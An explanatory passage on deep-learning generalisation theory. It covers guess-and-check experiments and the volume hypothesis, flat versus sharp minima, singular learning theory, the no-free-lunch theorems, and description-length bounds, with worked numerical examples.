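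Guess and check draws all of a network's parameters at random, tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and draws a completely new set if it does not. The networks it accepts are a random sample of those that fit the training data. Their accuracy on new inputs therefore depends on the architecture, the data and the distribution of the guesses, but not on an optimiser. If they do as well as networks trained by gradient descent, the optimiser is not the main cause of generalisation. The volume hypothesis predicts that they will, because it holds that, among the settings that fit, those that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that do not.

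### Why random parameters can favour simple functions

A single threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to count every setting. Let its two weights and its bias each be −1, 0 or 1, and let it output 1 if its total is above 0 and 0 otherwise. There are 27 settings:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including "and" and "or" | 1 each |
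| Three others, including exclusive-or | none |

"Always 0" has so many settings because, when the bias is −1, the unit can output 1 only if both weights are 1.

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with the answer 0. Of the 13 settings that fit them, 12 compute "always 0" and one computes "and", so guess and check predicts 0 for the unseen input (1, 1) with probability 12/13, or about 92%. A lookup table with one random bit per input would predict 0 or 1 with equal probability, because each function has exactly one setting. The unit's skew towards "always 0" helps if that is the true rule, but if the true rule is "and", the unit is wrong about 92% of the time and the table 50%.

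Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same effect in a real network. The parameter-function map assigns to each parameter setting the function the network computes with it. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion random parameter settings would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

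In fact some functions appeared again and again. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives about 1.1% for the most common one. If the pattern holds over the whole range, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression method could describe their list of 128 outputs briefly. This agrees with a general bound for maps of this kind,

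P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b depend on the map. The bound says that complicated functions must be rare. It does not say that every simple function is common, although Valle Pérez and colleagues cite results showing that randomly drawn functions usually lie close to it. When they trained the network on complicated target functions, it generalised badly.

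### From volume to a guarantee

The share of parameter settings that fit the training data also limits the error of guess and check. Consider a setting that is wrong on more than a share t of new inputs. The probability that it fits n independent examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). On average, then, settings that fit despite being this bad take up less than e^(−tn) of the space. If the settings that fit always take up at least a share p of the space, the probability that guess and check picks a bad one is less than e^(−tn)/p. This is at most δ when

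t = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 10,000 examples, p = e^(−1000) and δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 10% with 99% probability. A tiny share of the space can be enough for a low error bound, because the bound depends on the share only through its logarithm.

Unlike the capacity bounds discussed earlier, this kind of bound depends on the labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples with yes or no, and each parameter setting produces exactly one of them, so the average share p of parameter settings per labelling is 2⁻ⁿ. For a labelling with that share, ln(1/p)/n is 0.69, and an error limit of 69% is useless. This is the expected result for random labels, which can't be predicted. Real labels give a useful limit if random networks produce them with a probability much higher than 2⁻ⁿ.

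Valle Pérez and colleagues used a refined version of this argument, based on the share of settings that fit the actual training set. They estimated this share with a theory of very wide random networks and obtained fairly tight bounds that followed the true error on standard image datasets. To apply the bounds to trained networks, they assumed that stochastic gradient descent samples "close to uniformly" from the settings that fit. The guess-and-check experiments test that assumption more directly.

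### Sixteen photographs

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed and named the volume hypothesis, and tested it with guess and check. They used LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of MNIST handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with only 2 to 32 training examples. The network was easily large enough to overfit, since some parameter settings classified every training example correctly but got 10,000 test examples wrong. Yet networks found by guess and check did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

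Chiang and colleagues found that parity by comparing only networks with similar losses. Before calculating the loss, they rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size. Otherwise, a network that fits the training data could lower its loss simply by scaling up, since doubling all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without biases doubles its outputs and leaves its classifications unchanged. They acknowledge that gradient descent would have done much better if they hadn't matched the losses, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. But if gradient descent favours low-loss solutions, and those generalise better, matching on the loss removes part of the advantage that the experiment was meant to measure.

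Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. If the correct class's output leads by 10, the loss is below 0.00005. The gradient is then tiny too, so training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the examples.

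Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets by gradient descent and 2,000 by guess and check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the standard scale of starting weights, gradient descent averaged 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect which class the network chooses.

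They also used networks found by guess and check as starting points for gradient descent. These networks already classified all 16 images correctly, with an average test accuracy of 82.5%. Further training raised the average to 95%, and nearly every network improved. At least with 16 images, gradient descent therefore moves to a small part of the space of settings that fit, where networks generalise much better than is typical for that space.

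Without an optimiser, the networks still reach 82%, far above the 50% expected from random labelling. For this task, the architecture and the data therefore account for about 32 points above chance, and gradient descent adds about 14 more.

### More training data

Guess and check becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a guess has an even chance of getting each example right, fitting 32 examples takes about 4 billion guesses and fitting 100 takes about 10³⁰. To study larger training sets, researchers need a way other than blind guessing to estimate how many settings fit the data.

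Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings. A method from statistical physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with the same estimate g for every combination of accuracies.
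2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new network's accuracies.
3. Move to the new network with probability g/g′, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1, where g and g′ are the current estimates for the old and new combinations.
4. Increase the estimate for wherever the walk now is, and repeat.

The walk increasingly avoids combinations it has visited often, so it also visits rare ones. When it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts, and the algorithm refines them with smaller increases. The longest run took 645 hours.

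Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, evenly divided among ten classes. The table shows test accuracy for the basic network. The column for random networks gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Difference (points) |
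|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The difference generally shrank in a wider network and a deeper one too, although in the deeper network on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The test accuracies of the random networks clustered more tightly around the most common value as the training set grew.

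Pakman and colleagues suggest that two earlier results can both be right if the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. Peleg and Hein found a clear advantage for gradient descent, using at most 32 examples in their main experiments. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from molecular physics on much larger training sets. In many of their models, typical parameter settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as a highly optimised network.

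Gradient descent's lead in accuracy shrinks with more training images, but differences in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%, and the ratio of their test errors does not always fall. On MNIST, the basic random network made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. When gradient descent used small batches instead of the full training set, the ratio also fell on MNIST, from 1.6 to 1.4. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points in every network tested, so the data do not show that its advantage disappears at the size of ordinary training sets.

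Weights restricted to +1 and −1 have no gradients, so training used continuous weights that were rounded to +1 or −1 each time the network ran. Gradient descent might have a different advantage in networks that run with continuous weights.

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not an explanation in its own right. Whether a parameter setting generalises well depends on the correct answers to new inputs, so the training set alone cannot determine which settings are good. By contrast, the probability that random parameters produce a given function depends only on the architecture and the distribution from which the parameters are drawn.

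### Width and depth

Larger networks often generalise better, and comparing gradient descent with guess and check can show whether the optimiser is responsible. Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet from 269 parameters to 43,746 on MNIST, and also tested two other architectures and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Wider networks trained by gradient descent generalised better and had decision boundaries farther from the training examples. The results of guess and check hardly changed with width, and neither did the share of random parameter settings that fitted the training examples. In these experiments, the benefit of width came from gradient descent.

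Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check also improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights, which is not comparable across networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein measured the loss relative to the steepest slope of the network's output with respect to its input, the trend at a fixed loss reversed. They therefore based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

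Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check less accurate, while gradient descent either became less accurate or stayed the same. Random settings of the deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein attribute the drop in accuracy to the architecture, but only for these very small training sets, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

Pakman and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the width of the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random binary networks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons. Adding a layer sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

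A 2025 study by Alexander and colleagues examined matrix factorisation, where the model is a table of numbers written as a product of several parameter matrices. The training data contain some entries of the table, and the model has to predict the others. They proved that guess and check gets worse in this setting as the matrices become wider, which they believe is the first proof that it can be inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that guess and check gets better as the number of matrices grows.

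A two-by-two table shows how both effects can arise. Suppose three entries are known to be 1, and the true table has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. The fourth entry must then be 1 as well. Let each entry of the model be

Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + ... + aᵢₖbₖⱼ)/√k,

with all the a's and b's drawn independently from a standard bell curve. If the width k is 1, every possible table has rank one, so any guess that fits the three known entries also gets the fourth right. If k is very large, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries become practically independent of one another. Guesses that fit the three known entries then have an essentially random fourth entry. Depth works the other way. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the other, which makes it nearly rank one, so the fourth entry of a guess that fits will be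 close to 1.

In this example, depth helps because the true table has rank one. If the fourth entry were really −1, a preference for rank-one tables would be harmful. Neither the proofs nor the experiments give a general rule for whether a larger network makes random solutions better.

### Deep lifts

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a guarantee for random fits in ReLU networks of any depth, with continuous weights. The network has width W and depth D, and its weights and biases lie between −M and M. The learner picks a setting uniformly at random from all those whose output is within a small tolerance τ of the answer on every training example. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, approximates the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random fit is off by more than τ is at most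 of order

wdWD/n,

ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof uses the volume argument from earlier in this section. It needs a lower limit on the share p of settings that fit, and obtains one by hiding the small network inside the large one in a huge number of ways. Madhow and Wang call this deep lifting:

1. Extend the small network to depth D with layers that pass its values on unchanged. A ReLU unit with weight 1 and bias 0 does this, because the values it receives are never negative.
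2. In each layer of the large network, let w units copy the small network's units. Their weights to one another can vary slightly around the small network's weights.
3. Switch off the remaining W − w units. Give them biases close to −M and nearly zero weights from the copied units, so that their totals are negative and they output 0.
4. Let the weights leading out of the switched-off units take any value between −M and M. They multiply zero, so they have no effect.

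A hidden layer has W² weights, and steps 2 and 3 restrict only wW of them, along with the W biases. If W = 10,000 and w = 5, they restrict 50,000 of the layer's 100 million weights. Each restricted parameter reduces the volume by a factor of at most q, so the share of settings that fit is at least about q^(−wWD). Putting this share into the earlier formula gives an error of about wWD ln q/n.

The factor d comes from ln q. In earlier work, Buzaglo and colleagues had counted networks whose weights take only a limited set of values, so they could hold the copied weights exactly fixed. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, and the proof must allow each copied weight a small range. Tiny changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may need much narrower ranges. In the general bound, ln q is at most

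(d + 2) ln(16MwD(pX + 2)/τ)

for τ below 1, where p now stands for the number of inputs and X for their largest size. Some deep networks are less sensitive than this, and the theorem gives a better rate for them.

If w = 5, d = 2, D = 10, M = 1, τ = 0.01 and there are ten inputs between −1 and 1, then ln q is at most about 55. With W = 10,000, the large network has about 900 million parameters, and the bound falls below 1 at about 28 million examples, leaving out the remaining constant. The guarantee therefore covers heavily over-parameterised networks. With W = 100, however, the network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, and the bound doesn't limit the error until there are about 276,000 examples.

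The guarantee depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, even though the learner does not know that network or try to find it. It is useful only if that network is small, which is an assumption about the data. If the labels are random, no small network fits them, and the guarantee is useless.

The small network does not have to match the true function perfectly. A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary has no continuous approximation that is accurate everywhere, but a steep ramp is wrong only on a thin strip around the boundary. A version of the theorem covers this case, adding an error of about W times the probability that an input falls in the strip.

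Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the n training labels by a limited amount. The random fit must reproduce the false labels, but its error relative to the true function is still at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each false label, with about m/D spikes in each layer. This requires some extra width, a larger range of weights, and inputs that are not too concentrated. The spikes are needed only to prove that enough volume exists, and a typical random fit need not contain anything like them.

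This part of the result is weak for ordinary rates of noise. If a share ε of the labels is false, the bound is at least about Wε, so in a network of width 100, false labels on 1% of the examples make it useless. For a fixed rate of noise, the bound also stops improving as data accumulate and eventually gets slowly worse because of a logarithmic factor.

Nobody could use the rule for training. In the first numerical example, the proof guarantees only that at least one guess in about e^(28,000,000) fits. Madhow and Wang chose this unrealistic learner because it has no optimiser whose bias towards particular solutions could explain the result. Their theorem shows that generalisation does not always require such a bias. It does not show that gradient descent picks a typical fit, and gradient descent did not do so in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

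### Flat and sharp minima

The volume hypothesis is closely related to an older idea, that flat minima, where shifting the parameters barely raises the loss, generalise better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reviews two reasons to expect this. First, the parameters of a flat minimum can be stored with fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler. Second, small shifts of the parameters also move the boundary between classes, so if they don't change how the network classifies the training examples, the boundary is probably not very close to those examples.

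Flatter minima also have more volume. A minimum that is twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. With a million parameters, even a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume, so a method that lands at random would almost always land in the wider minimum.

Dinh and colleagues raised a basic objection in 2017. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a number and dividing the next layer by it leaves the function unchanged but can make the minimum as sharp as we like. Take the network f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) and one training example, x = 1 with the answer 1. For positive w the squared loss is (aw − 1)², and at any perfect fit its sharpness is 2(a² + w²):

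| a | w | Output on any positive x | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | x | about 20,000 |

The two networks agree on every input, including negative ones, where both output 0, so they generalise equally well even though one minimum is 5,000 times as sharp as the other. Sharpness measured this way therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises. It does affect which setting training reaches, because gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 is unstable where the sharpness is above 200. This excludes the sharper setting but not the function, which the flatter setting also computes.

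Researchers often reduce the problem by scaling each shift to the size of the weights it affects. Fan and colleagues did this when measuring the volumes of minima. From a trained network, they moved the parameters in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go in each before the training loss exceeded a threshold. To estimate the volume, they raised each distance to the power N, the number of parameters, and averaged the results. This estimate covers only the region that straight lines from the minimum can reach, and with so many dimensions, the longest of the 500 distances largely determines it. But the volumes often differed so much that the order of the minima was clear.

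Their main experiment compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum of the loss on those 60. In one design, the network trained on all the images got 97.7% of the test images right, while a network trained on only 60 got 67.5%. But the network trained on 60 images had the larger and flatter minimum of the loss on those images. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

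Training found large minima, as the usual account and Fan and colleagues' version of the volume hypothesis predict. Much better solutions existed, but their minima were too small for training to find. Contrary to the usual account, the flatter minimum generalised worse. More data helped because the previously largest minimum quickly lost volume or disappeared as the training set grew, and one that generalised better became the largest.

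In the image tasks, the longest distance fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. For the MNIST design above, the exponent was −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced the distance to about 28% of its earlier value. In a network with 10,000 parameters, reducing the distance that much in every direction would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10^5,500.

Most sharp minima still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the resulting minima usually had much less volume than those from ordinary training, measured on the loss for the correct examples. Their small volume can explain why ordinary training does not find them. When the team kept the data fixed and changed the optimiser, flatter minima tended to generalise better. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameter settings where the loss stays low throughout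 a small neighbourhood, increased both the volume and the test accuracy. Flatness can therefore help when comparing solutions for one dataset, but it can mislead when the solutions come from different amounts of data.

Modular arithmetic did not follow the pattern seen in images. With larger training sets, training sometimes found a smaller minimum than those found with still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many similar small minima could together take up a large volume, but they did not measure the total. During grokking, the volume fell steadily while the training loss hardly changed and the test accuracy rose. The network was moving from a large minimum where it memorised the training data to a small one where it generalised, the opposite of what a simple preference for flatness would predict.

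### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory gives a more precise account of volume. It studies a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability distribution over parameter settings and gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. With n examples and an average loss of L(θ), the weight of a setting θ is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(θ)).

The theory concerns models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. Being able to change parameters without changing the loss increases the volume of nearly optimal settings. Suppose there are two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below 0.000001 cover an area of about 0.000003. If the loss is a², so that b has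 no effect, they cover 0.004, over a thousand times as much.

In general, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The number λ is called the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold. It is 1 for the loss a² + b² and ½ for the loss a². Since e^(−nL) is small unless the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, a region whose lowest loss is L₀ has a total weight of about

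e^(−nL₀) · n^(−λ).

The learner therefore favours regions where nL₀ + λ ln n is small. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ eventually becomes more probable as n grows. With a million examples, a difference of ½ in λ makes that region about a thousand times as probable as the other. A simple function that leaves more of the network unused has a smaller λ, so the learner favours it without any explicit penalty on complexity. Deep lifting relies on similar freedom, though it counts a whole set of settings and does not need n to be very large.

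The essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that singular learning theory does not explain generalisation, because the theory does not ensure that a small learning coefficient λ goes with a simple function. Its example is a learner that fits polynomials with 15 parameters, arranged so that, according to the essay, the theory favours a more complicated solution than necessary.

The family of curves from the opening section, x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), gives a smaller example, since every c fits the four training points. Suppose the adjustable parameter is θ, between −2 and 2. The table shows what length of this interval brings c within 0.01 of each value:

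| How c depends on θ | Near the straight line (c = 0) | Near the weaving curve (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| c = θ² | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| c = 1 − θ² | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Both versions are smooth, and both can represent the line and the weaving curve. In one, random parameters are ten times as likely to produce a function near the line as one near the weaving curve. In the other, those odds are reversed. The theory describes both correctly, but which one resembles a neural network depends on the network's parameter-function map.

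Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, was not sure that the essay's example had the learning coefficients it needed, but accepted that some such example exists. He replied that λ measures how complex a function is to represent with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. This answers the charge that the theory is mistaken about complexity, but it doesn't explain why the functions that are easy for a network to represent should be the ones that occur in practice.

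Researchers also disagree about whether results about Bayesian learners apply to gradient descent at all. A Bayesian learner weighs every setting of the parameters, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. In the earlier linear example, gradient descent from zero always ends at (1, 2) and predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior between −5 and 5 spreads its weight along the line of exact fits, θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, and its predictions for that input range from −5 to 5.

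*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* treats this difference as unimportant because it considers gradient descent similar in practice to sampling at random from the settings that fit. Mingard and colleagues had argued for such a similarity in 2021. Peleg and Hein object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation requires infinitely wide networks, and their own experiments with 16 images contradict it for small networks. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that the approximation may become more accurate with more data, but the two methods still differed clearly at 600 images. The Bayesian theory may still indicate which regions training tends to reach, even where its probabilities are wrong.

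The essay also objects that the theorem about small λ holds in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees generalisation for well-behaved learners. The theorem also assumes a loss smoother than that of a ReLU network. But the essay accepts that the theory might explain sudden changes during training, such as grokking.

Settling the dispute about gradient descent would not by itself explain generalisation. A Bayesian learner predicts well on average if the true functions come from its prior. In the curve example, a learner with c = 1 − θ² predicts well when most of the true functions are weaving curves, and badly when most are straight lines.

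## What the data must supply

A preference for some fits over others, whether it comes from the training algorithm, the starting weights or the parameter-function map, helps only if it suits the true functions. An explanation of generalisation therefore needs an assumption about the data. The no-free-lunch theorems show, essentially by counting, that this holds for every learner.

### Counting the possible labellings

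Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example about oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A learner has to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight possible bowls. Suppose the learner has seen six of them, and none was tasty. There are four ways to label the other two bowls. The table shows how many of those bowls each of two learners predicts correctly.

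| Which unseen bowls are tasty | Learner that predicts "not tasty" for both | Learner that predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one right out of two. The six known labels make no difference, because all four labellings of the other two bowls are possible whatever those six labels are. If all 256 labellings of the eight bowls are equally likely, every learner averages 50% on the bowls it has not seen.

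The result also applies to methods for choosing between learners. Developers normally keep the model with the lowest error on held-out examples, but *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a scientist who keeps the one with the highest. Both methods have the same average error on unseen inputs when all labellings are weighted equally. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the result by pairing each source of data on which a classifier does well with an "inverse" source on which it does badly.

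But treating all labellings as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it makes every label an independent coin toss, so the labels of some inputs carry no information about the labels of others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that any rule that makes predictions from data alone must have an inductive bias, so no such rule works for every problem.

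When some labellings are more likely than others, learners can differ in their average accuracy. Suppose that, of the four labellings in the table, the one where both bowls are "not tasty" has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. The learner that predicts "not tasty" for both bowls is then right 80% of the time on average, and the other learner 20%. Each figure is the sum of the learner's accuracy under each labelling multiplied by that labelling's probability. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* expresses the performance of any learner as a sum of this kind. A learner does well if it is accurate on the likely labellings.

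In practice, labellings are far from equally likely, and those that follow a short rule are common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit this structure. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs the data. Almost all labellings have no description much shorter than the list of labels. There are 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 photographs with yes or no, but fewer than 2^49,901 programs of at most 49,900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2^99 can be shortened by even 100 bits.

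### Why smoothness in the input is not enough

A natural assumption about real data is that similar inputs have similar answers. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Five examples, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, are then enough to predict every value to within 0.1, because every input is at most 0.1 from an example.

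If each input is a list of d such numbers, the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. Divide each side of the cube into five equal parts, which gives 5ᵈ small cubes with sides of 0.2. Let the true function be 0 on the surface of every small cube. Inside each one, let it equal either plus or minus the distance to the nearest face, so that it reaches 0.1 or −0.1 at the centre. The function is 1-Lipschitz whichever sign we choose for each small cube.

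If a small cube contains no training example, the data give no information about whether the function rises or falls there. Any prediction at its centre will be off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, with small cubes in place of bowls. To guarantee an error below 0.1 everywhere, a learner needs at least one example in every small cube:

| Numbers per input | Examples needed |
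|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | about 10 million |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | about 10^2,147 |

Theorists call this the curse of dimensionality. Stronger smoothness assumptions help, but usually not enough. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites a 1989 theorem about approximating functions that take d numbers as input and have smoothness r, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Any continuous method of approximation needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters to come within ε of every such function. With r = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters for inputs of 20 numbers and 10^1,536 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks work with far fewer, so the essay concludes that real problems must have some structure beyond smoothness.

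Distance between inputs can also be a poor measure of similarity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two faces turned at nearly the same angle may have very different pixels. A network can learn features that are similar for such photographs, and it can then predict an angle of 60 degrees after being trained only on quite different angles.

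### A bound for functions with short descriptions

If the true rule has a short description, we can get a guarantee that does not depend on the number of dimensions. We derive it by changing one step of the earlier capacity bound, which divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among M functions. We now give larger shares of δ to functions with shorter descriptions.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a language for describing functions. No description may be the beginning of another, so that it is always clear where a description ends.
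2. Give a function with a description of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ. This is the probability that a series of coin tosses starts with that description. A series can start with at most one description, so the weights add up to at most 1.
3. For any one function, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the expected error exceeds the training error by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Choose t for each function so that this limit equals 2⁻ᵏδ.
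4. Add up these limits. The probability that even one function exceeds its own t is at most δ.

Solving for t gives

R ≤ R̂ + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for all describable functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound therefore also covers whichever of these functions training chooses. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is:

| What the description contains | Bits | Added term |
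|---|---|---|
| A short rule | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| A longer rule | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Memorised random labels, ten classes | about 166,000 | 1.07 |

For the memorised labels the added term exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. The 166,000 bits come from 50,000 labels at 3.32 bits each. A network that fits random labels almost never has a description much shorter than this, because the network and the photographs together are enough to reproduce all the labels. Unlike the capacity bounds, this bound can therefore be small for real labels even though it is useless for random ones.

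If the training error is zero, the earlier guess-and-check argument gives a smaller added term, (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. This is 0.014 for 1,000 bits and 0.14 for 10,000 bits.

The derivation assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, but not that the true rule is simple. It gives a low limit on the error only if some function with a short description fits the examples, and whether one exists depends on the data. If the labels are chosen by coin toss, such a function is unlikely to exist, so the derivation is compatible with the no-free-lunch result.

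### Wilson's case that deep learning is not mysterious

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind, which theorists have known for decades, already explain much of what people find puzzling about deep learning. A developer can apply one to a trained network simply by measuring the training error and the size of the file that stores the network, then using the file size as k, with a small correction for marking where the description ends.

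This works only if the file is small. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues applied a refined version of the bound to a network with millions of parameters. They showed, with at least 95% probability, that the network gets at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs wrong. To reach the same figure with the zero-error formula above, a network would need a description of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. Millions of ordinary 32-bit weights take up thousands of times as much space.

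Some critics object that such bounds apply only to an unrealistically compressed version of the network. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters do not depend on this kind of compression.

According to Wilson, a good learner combines a flexible model with a "soft" bias, which favours simple functions without ruling out complicated ones. Wilson shows that polynomials can have such a bias too. One example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that doubles with every higher power. It fitted data from two structured curves reasonably well, but it could also fit pure noise perfectly. In another comparison, with 10 to 100 training examples, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial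 of the same order on all three target functions. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise on structured data.

The bound guarantees that a compressible network with low training error will generalise, but it does not explain why training finds a compressible network when so many others fit the data. It applies to the network after training, and would be equally valid if that network had been found by guess and check.

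Wilson's answer is essentially the volume hypothesis, plus the claim that simple solutions take up a larger share of the parameter space in larger networks. The evidence includes Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiments, which Peleg and Hein's later comparison called into question for small networks and very small training sets. Wilson accepts that we do not yet know why larger models seem biased towards more compressible solutions.

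The choice of language also matters. Wilson notes that switching languages lengthens a description by at most the size of a translation program, typically no more than kilobytes, which is negligible for terabytes of data but not for CIFAR-10. One extra kilobyte is 8,000 bits, and adding it to a 1,000-bit description raises the added term from 0.08 to 0.25. A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* similarly suggested that such constants matter more when the dataset is small. With limited data, a learner needs a bias that suits the problem, and a general preference for simplicity may not be enough.

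### Changing the bias of a network

The case for a simplicity bias would be stronger if changing the bias changed how well a network generalises. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to change the bias. Like Valle Pérez and colleagues, they used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs and measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

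The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In such a network, the spread σ of the random starting weights controls the bias toward simple functions. When σ is large, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, so similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. Random networks are then less likely to compute simple functions. In ReLU networks, changing σ has hardly any effect on the bias.

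Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped as soon as the networks fitted all 64, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Typically, the networks with σ = 1 found functions simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 found more complex ones.

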